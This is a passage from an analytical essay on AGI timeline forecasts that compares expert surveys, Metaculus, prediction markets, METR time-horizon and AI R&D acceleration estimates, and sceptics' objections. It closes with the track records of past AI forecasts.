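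The example is adapted from *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, who found that the original report mixed up three questions. The main text described the probability of rapid progress, a footnote described the probability that panellists would choose "rapid", and the survey question was about the share who would. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so the first panellist's best answer is the average of the possible shares, 36%. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

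Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey, especially when the scenario descriptions fill several pages. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question. If many others did the same, some answers are probabilities and some are shares, and nobody can now separate them. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. That wording matches the question, but we still can't tell from it how respondents understood the question.

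The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas it can count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that a panellist who will call progress rapid no matter what can still give useful information about everyone else. He added that the report's main findings rest on many questions and don't depend on this one, which titotal accepted. But titotal's remedy is better than the original design. It would ask experts directly for the probability of each scenario, which gives their own opinion, and ask separately how the panel will vote, which can be scored.

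Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Bouchard put the chance of all this by 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000, and suspected that calling the scenario "slow" had pushed the answers towards faster progress. That estimate looks much too low for the programming part, given what the Mythos preview could already do in May 2026. The objection to the wording is stronger, because panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no separate option.

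The error matters for the later surveys because many of their forecasts assume one of these scenarios. The forecast of 5% growth is unaffected, since panellists were only asked to suppose that progress is rapid. But turning it into an overall growth forecast requires the probability of rapid progress, and the 23% is not a measure of that.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Experts may give a wide range of answers because each is unsure, or because each is fairly sure of something different. LEAP's data can separate the two because panellists give a median and quartiles for many quantities. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's three numbers and pool the curves into one distribution. They then split its variance, a measure of spread, into the average variance of the individual curves and the variance of their means.

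Suppose two experts forecast the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030. One expects 10% and the other 30%, and each gives a probability distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within the two forecasts is 10², or 100. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from each expert's own uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them.

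The real results are close to this. Across all the questions where the split could be calculated, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. On the real question about work hours, the median forecast was 18%, and the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from about 7% to 35%.

Someone who consults a single expert will therefore tend to underestimate how uncertain the field is. If an expert's own variance is 49% of the total, their standard deviation is the square root of that, or 70% of the pooled one. Even if debate led every panellist to agree on the same central estimate, about half of the variance would remain, because none of them claims to know the answer precisely.

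The split varies by question. Disagreement accounted for 59% on the share of new drug sales in 2030 that will come from drugs discovered with AI. Panellists gave no numbers outside the quartiles, so the curves there are guesses. Most of these questions concern quantities such as investment, electricity use or robotaxi rides over the next few years, so the even split may not hold for AGI, which experts don't all picture in the same way.

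### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

A forecaster who answers a date question on Metaculus draws a probability curve over the possible dates. The platform averages each person's latest curve, giving more weight to recent ones, and reports the median of the result as the community prediction. As in AI Impacts' survey, that date may not be one that any forecaster would name. Participants are self-selected, and most compete for points and reputation rather than money.

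Two of Metaculus' questions are about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has the less demanding criteria. According to a 2023 summary by The Decoder, an AI news site, a single system must do several things that an educated person can do. These include answering the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the questions, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must also be able to explain its work.

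The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test. The judges try to expose it with difficult questions and can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also answer expert questions in many fields, program well and, given a suitable robot body, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. Both questions also require someone to have tested the system and announced it publicly.

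Forecasts for the harder question have moved back and forth. The first figures in the table come from Metaculus, and those for February and March 2026 are taken from dated copies kept by the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

| Date of forecast | Median for the harder question | Middle half of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
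| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | – |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – |

Two versions of Metaculus's question list from July 2026 give different median dates. One gives November 2030 for the harder question and September 2027 for the easier one, while the other gives October 2032 and August 2028. The later pair fits better with the forecast from March, so October 2032 is the safer date to quote for the harder question. This discrepancy is a reason not to read much into small changes. The median also moved 21 months earlier in about two months in early 2025, and seven months earlier in less than three weeks in early 2026.

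Between February 2025 and February 2026 the median moved three years later, although AI systems had improved greatly. Arithmetic explains part of the shift. In February 2025 the community put a 25% probability on AGI arriving before October 2026. If a forecaster held that curve and then learned only that October 2026 had come without AGI, they would remove that 25% and split the remaining 75% in half. Their new median would be the date by which the old curve gave a 62.5% probability of AGI (25% + 37.5%). This is about halfway between the old median of 2030 and the old upper quartile of 2038, so their median would move to about 2034 even without disappointing news. Real forecasters learned much more than that, and if most of it made them expect AGI sooner, we would expect a median somewhat before 2034.

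The terms of the questions can also make the forecast dates later. Better chatbots don't bring a system closer to assembling a model car, and a company with a system that could pass every test has little reason to make it play a video game from 1984. In 2023, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026 for the easier question, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. The question was still open in July 2026. Changes in who is forecasting can also move the date. The harder question had 1,437 forecasters in December 2024 and about 1,800 by early 2026, and newcomers' forecasts get more weight than those that haven't been updated for a year.

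Even the latest of these medians is much earlier than LEAP's. Metaculus users give about a 50% chance of AGI, as their question defines it, by the early 2030s, while LEAP's experts give about a 40% chance by 2050 under their own definition. Differences between the questions explain some of this gap. Passing a fixed set of tests is probably easier than outperforming very good professionals in every office occupation, although Metaculus requires robotics and LEAP does not. Self-selection may explain more of the gap, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to forecast it. General forecasting skill seems a poor explanation, because LEAP's superforecasters have better-documented records than Metaculus users, and their dates are close to those of LEAP's experts.

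### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents corresponds roughly to a 20% probability. Traders can lose money on careless bets, and people with better information can profit by acting on it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, these markets have grown from an obscure hobby into an industry worth billions of dollars, in which AI programs now also trade. Their prices deserve serious attention when the question is, for example, who will win an election next month.

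Prices on AGI deserve much less weight, mainly because the money is tied up for so long. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI exists in ten years, the market pays no interest on stakes, and a savings account pays 4%. A guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. A trader who thinks AGI has a 20% chance should therefore pay no more than 0.2 × 68, or about 14 cents, to bet on it. She should pay no more than 0.8 × 68, or about 54 cents, for the opposite bet, which pays $1 if AGI doesn't exist. Because the two bets together cost $1, she can get that price only if the contract on AGI costs at least 46 cents. If it costs between 14 and 46 cents, she does better to leave her money in the bank, even if she thinks the price is wrong. For a one-year contract, that range is only 19 to 23 cents.

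The payout from a bet on AGI is also less attractive than it looks. If AGI makes everyone much richer, an extra dollar will be worth less to the winner, and if it causes a catastrophe, the exchange may not survive to pay out. Both possibilities discourage people from betting on AGI, which pushes the price below the probability they actually assign to it.

Markets on AGI also need someone to judge whether it has arrived. The play-money market *Will we get AGI before 2026?* defined AGI loosely, as AI that can learn and reason about many kinds of problems as a person can. Traders therefore had to predict the judge's opinion as well as the progress of the technology. In April 2025 the price implied a 5% chance.

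A market with stricter terms can still give an unreliable forecast if few people trade on it. The play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the terms of Metaculus's harder question. In December 2025 its expected date was 2036, apparently based on trades by just 23 people, so one or two confident traders could have moved it by years.

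## Forecasts built from trends, and doubts about the technology

Unlike most panellists and traders, people who forecast by extending trends usually show how they arrive at their dates, so anyone can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. The best known of them work at the AI Futures Project, a small group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, and they expect very capable AI much sooner than LEAP's experts do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027.

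The group defines its milestones mostly by what an AI company would choose to do. An automated coder is good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it roughly AGI with a very high bar. The forecasters give probabilities from 35% to 65% that it will be reached before 2028.

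These forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, so a reader who thinks a slowdown likely should lower them.

### METR's time horizon

The AI Futures Project first based its dates on METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. The models almost always succeed at tasks that take people a minute, and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a person takes, and the model may finish much faster.

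On this measure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. If METR requires an 80% success rate instead, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 1 hour 10 minutes.

METR evaluated a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in the set, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

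### From a horizon to a date

To estimate when AI could take over coding, a forecaster needs the current horizon, the time it takes to double, and the horizon at which AI could do this. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. The horizon would reach a working year in July 2028 if it doubled every four months, close to the recent pace, and in the spring of 2030 if it doubled every seven months, roughly the average since 2019.

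The other assumptions matter too. Each row of the table changes one thing in the four-month calculation, which starts in March 2026.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours to one working year, at four months per doubling | 7.0 | July 2028 |
| Seven months per doubling | 7.0 | April 2030 |
| Target of three working years | 8.6 | January 2029 |
| Current horizon of 8.5 hours | 7.9 | Autumn 2028 |
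| Current horizon of 55 hours | 5.2 | Late 2027 |
| 80% success, starting from 3.1 hours | 9.3 | April 2029 |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the one before | 7.0 | Late 2027 |

METR's wide interval for Mythos moves the forecast date by less than a year, because an error in the starting point adds or removes only a few doublings, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the length of every doubling.

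The last row shows a superexponential trend, in which the doublings themselves speed up. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many fit into 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2029. An infinite horizon could make sense, because an AI that can do a ten-year project may need no further skill to do a hundred-year one. The AI Futures Project accepts that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will be superexponential, and that their predictions differ vastly as a result. It also doubts that anyone can say what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

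In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. One of several reasons was a cut in the horizon required, at 80% success, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. The cut came from a judgement about how long a horizon is enough, which can't be settled by any benchmark.

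### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift an automated coder would provide at 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

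Nobody knows the current uplift well. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. The same calculation gives the spring of 2030 if the starting uplift is 1.04 and September 2027 if it is 4.

The doubling time is no more certain. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling every two months. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the change in method. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate, partly out of deference to colleagues. Staff surveys are weak evidence in general. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report, criticised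 the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

The group's third method starts from the revenue of the leading AI developer. Its revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn.

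All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if separate teams had produced it, but the same few people chose the parameters for every method. They concede that they may unconsciously have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

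### How AI could speed up its own development

If AI helps to build better AI, the trend should speed up, and the group's full model allows for this. How much it speeds up depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining research gets harder.

Suppose it takes 12 months to double the efficiency of AI software, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling also needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, because the easy ideas are gone, the next one takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months. The one after that takes less than 7, and in principle endless doublings fit into 48 months. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the next takes 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows down even as AI does more of the work. Forecasters who expect an "intelligence explosion" think we are in the first situation, at least for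 a while. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for such an explosion. In the same month, a paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, cited tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Most of the data come from the companies themselves. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In September it said that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Those percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

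Neither figure measures how fast the models are improving. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

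### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR had seen the private report because its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

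The result depends a good deal on the choice of analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also acknowledges, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison.

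Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* grants that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of internal models make that reading hard to sustain, but nobody outside the company can check those scores.

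METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by expanding its computing power faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the estimate of 1.9, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with the figure of 1.4 for all developers gives only about 1.3.

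Employees reported far larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, those using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for an earlier model. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, they could be consistent with a doubling of pace. Suppose researchers' own work takes up half the time between an idea and a result, and waiting for experiments takes up the other half. If their work goes 12 times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, and even infinitely fast work would raise that only to 2.

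To go beyond such a ceiling, AI would have to choose better experiments as well as code them faster. Forecasters call the ability to choose good experiments "research taste", and much of their debate is now about how quickly AI is acquiring it. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

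### The dates after METR's report

Before METR published its report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. Now both expect one in 2027. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single reason for the change. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given AI less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026.

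They then estimated the date again in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
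| Tom Davidson's simple model of runaway software progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The six items on the list amount to fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, several of them on METR's estimate in particular, and Davidson's model gives a date only by assuming that a software explosion happens. If METR's 1.9 is too high, most of these dates are too early.

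A forecaster should also be careful with a measurement that was almost impossible under her model. The model may be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues discuss several ways it might be. But the measurement may be wrong too, and METR's own range includes values that were much more likely under the model. The February 2027 date assumes the speed-up of 1.7. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this implied slower growth in the model. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

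Other people who take rapid progress seriously were more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He also thinks that anyone surprised by METR's report hadn't been paying attention, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. He has a fair point about the size of the shift, because the report moved the public estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9. Much of its effect on forecasters must have come from their trust in METR.

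### Reliability and compounding errors

Technical sceptics question whether these trends measure the right thing and whether they can continue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects that the 50% success bar is too low for work such as accounting, where someone who got half of their clients' tax returns wrong would soon lose those clients.

The philosopher Toby Ord has shown how much an AI's time horizon could shrink if a higher success rate is required. In a simple model he considers, an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work, so its chance of success falls exponentially with task length. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. METR put Mythos's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours, which is shorter than this simple model predicts.

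But requiring a higher success rate only delays the date, as long as horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. Getting from 14 minutes back to 16 hours takes about six doublings, or two years at the recent rate. How much a failure matters also depends on the job. A company can run an AI ten times on a programming problem and keep the version that passes its tests. Marcus's objection is strongest for work where that isn't possible, such as a negotiation or a report that takes an expert as long to check as to write.

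Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models will never reach human-level intelligence. These models produce text by predicting one small piece at a time, and he argues that small errors accumulate. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and the system can't recover from a mistake, it gets through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. LeCun also argues that text contains too little of what people and animals learn from seeing and handling things, and that a capable system would need an internal model of the physical world to plan with.

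Software tasks that take a person many hours involve thousands of steps, so today's systems clearly recover from some of their errors. They run their code, read the error messages and try again. This is good evidence against the simple version of the compounding argument. But METR's tasks involve no physical work, so the results don't show whether a language model can learn to repair a boiler. LeCun's doubts therefore remain serious for HLMI, which includes physical work, but are much less serious for an automated coder.

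### Returns to computing power

Ord also expects progress to slow from 2027 because of its cost. Each further step in ability has required many times more computing power. Companies recently found a cheaper source of gains in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, but it was cheap largely because they had done so little of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as the rest of training, a tenfold increase in it raises the total bill by about 9%. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase makes the total bill 5.5 times as large. The trend measured while reinforcement learning was cheap would then be a poor guide to later progress.

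METR's findings count against an immediate slowdown, at least at Anthropic, where progress sped up without faster growth in computing power, but they can't refute a prediction about 2027 and later. Better algorithms could make up for worse returns to computing power if AI finds them fast enough. Whether the feedback loop takes off also depends on how fast AI finds them.

Many researchers have doubts like Ord's about simply making models bigger. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But companies keep changing their approaches, and a respondent could give that answer and still expect AGI within ten years from a method nobody has tried yet.

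Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led work on self-driving at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but numerous. For example, models couldn't learn from experience and retain what they learned, as a new employee does. He had also seen at Tesla that each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% and from 99% to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before. Coding systems have improved a great deal since then, perhaps faster than he expected. But in METR's tests, models start every task afresh, so a longer horizon doesn't show that a model would get better at a job over six months.

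### Benchmarks and work without a clear score

Recent results make it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what it has seen. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with software that includes memory features designed by OpenAI. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though Epoch AI corrected and shortened the set between those dates. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics,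 in a form that a computer can check.

A computer can score the answers to all of these tasks, which also makes them good material for training. Most office work can't be scored this way. A manager who asks for a plan to win back customers may not know for a year whether the plan was good, and may never know whether another would have done better.

The difference is large even within software. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI's 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or about 17 months at the recent pace. So two people who use the same doubling time could disagree about the date by well over a year and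 a half if one is thinking of easily checked tasks and the other of a company's everyday work.

Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size, because a constant gap only delays the forecast date, while a growing one means that AI's progress on everyday work follows a slower trend. Redwood Research sees no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing records that OpenAI and Google have released of how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of real research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

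Naam's evidence is closer than any benchmark to the work a superhuman AI researcher would do, and it is the best reason to doubt a date of 2027. But it covers only a few months, and employees decide which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over messier jobs as the models improve, the measured horizon could stay flat. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration. OpenAI could settle much of this by giving each new model the same sample of past jobs and having staff judge the results without knowing which model did the work.

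## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasters who disagree about 2027 will soon learn who was closer, but most forecasts from surveys and panels can't be checked for decades. Until then, the best guide to how far to trust them is how accurate the same forecasters have been in the past. Track records have proved useful in other fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organisers scored every forecast, which let them identify people and methods that did much better than the rest.

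There is limited evidence on how well people forecast AI. Nearly all the forecasts that can be checked so far were about what AI would be able to do within about three years, and many were about scores on specific tests. However, people disagree most about how AI will affect the economy and society over several decades.

The long-range forecasts that have already failed are also a biased sample. A 2005 forecast that human-level AI would exist by 2020 was wrong, but nobody can show whether a forecast of 2100 is just as wrong until such AI arrives or the century ends. So as long as human-level AI doesn't exist, every forecast that has failed will have given too early a date, even if most people expect such AI later than it will actually arrive.

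### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

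By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
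| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

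The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small differences between groups of participants could easily have been chance. The experts' better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own field.

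Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Both rules did well because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

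The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run dangers to trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy and those views. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about human extinction than the least accurate. The scores therefore give hardly any help in deciding whether to believe the pessimists or the optimists about 2100.

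### One large error or a lasting bias

The superforecasters' probabilities implied a chance of between about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 43 that all four AI results in the table would occur. The lower figure assumes that the results were independent, and would be overwhelming evidence of poor calibration. The higher figure, which is the lowest probability in the table (2.3%), assumes that the results were certain to occur together or not at all. The results were linked, because better language models raised performance on all four tests, but nobody knows where in this range the true chance lies.

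Astral Codex Ten describes the same disagreement among experts on forecasting. Some think that people made one big error about AI between 2022 and 2026 that affected many forecasts, and that future forecasts won't necessarily be too low. Others think that the usual methods work badly for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened and adjust a little for present circumstances. In AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the tendency of models to improve as they get larger, may have done better.

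Repeated misses suggest a lasting bias, since forecasters had the chance to learn from the early ones. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. The Millennium Problems are a handful of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, including the Riemann Hypothesis. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of them that year at only 5%.

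LEAP's experts made a similar mistake in late 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

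This miss looks worse than it was. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems at the time. With so few, one lucky solution moves the score by almost seven percentage points. The four best models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. Two more problems is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence that AI had made five years' progress in a few weeks.

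### Forecasts that came too early

The best-known failed forecasts overestimated progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. By 1985 machines could do very little of that work.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton later conceded that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. A program that reads scans well doesn't replace a radiologist, who also decides which scans a patient needs and discusses the results with other doctors.

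Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. Waymo later sold driverless rides, but they were still a tiny share of the market in 2025.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, though by a smaller margin. Its authors compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and concluded that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later put the figure nearer 75%. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until about March 2028. At 75%, it would happen in about November 2027. The authors graded their own work, and reducing the results to a single percentage required many judgements. Even so, a delay of eight to twelve months is small compared with the decades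 between their forecast and most others.

The table sets these forecasts beside those that were too slow. It also includes one from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and one from Metaculus.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022: at most a 9% chance of Olympiad gold | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow | Test result |
| LEAP experts, 2025: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 33% soon afterwards | Too slow | Test result |
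| AI researchers, 2016: good high-school essays by 2026 | Chatbots wrote them by about 2023 | Too slow | One task |
| Simon, 1965: any human work by 1985 | Not reached | Too fast | All work |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists by about 2021 | Hospitals still train radiologists | Too fast | One task and a profession |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | None | Too fast | Products in use |
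| *AI 2027*, 2025: very rapid progress | 65% to 75% of the pace | Too fast | Mainly capability |
| Metaculus users, 2023: "weakly general" AI by January 2026 | Question still open in July 2026 | Too fast | Several tests by one system |

### Test scores and effects on the world

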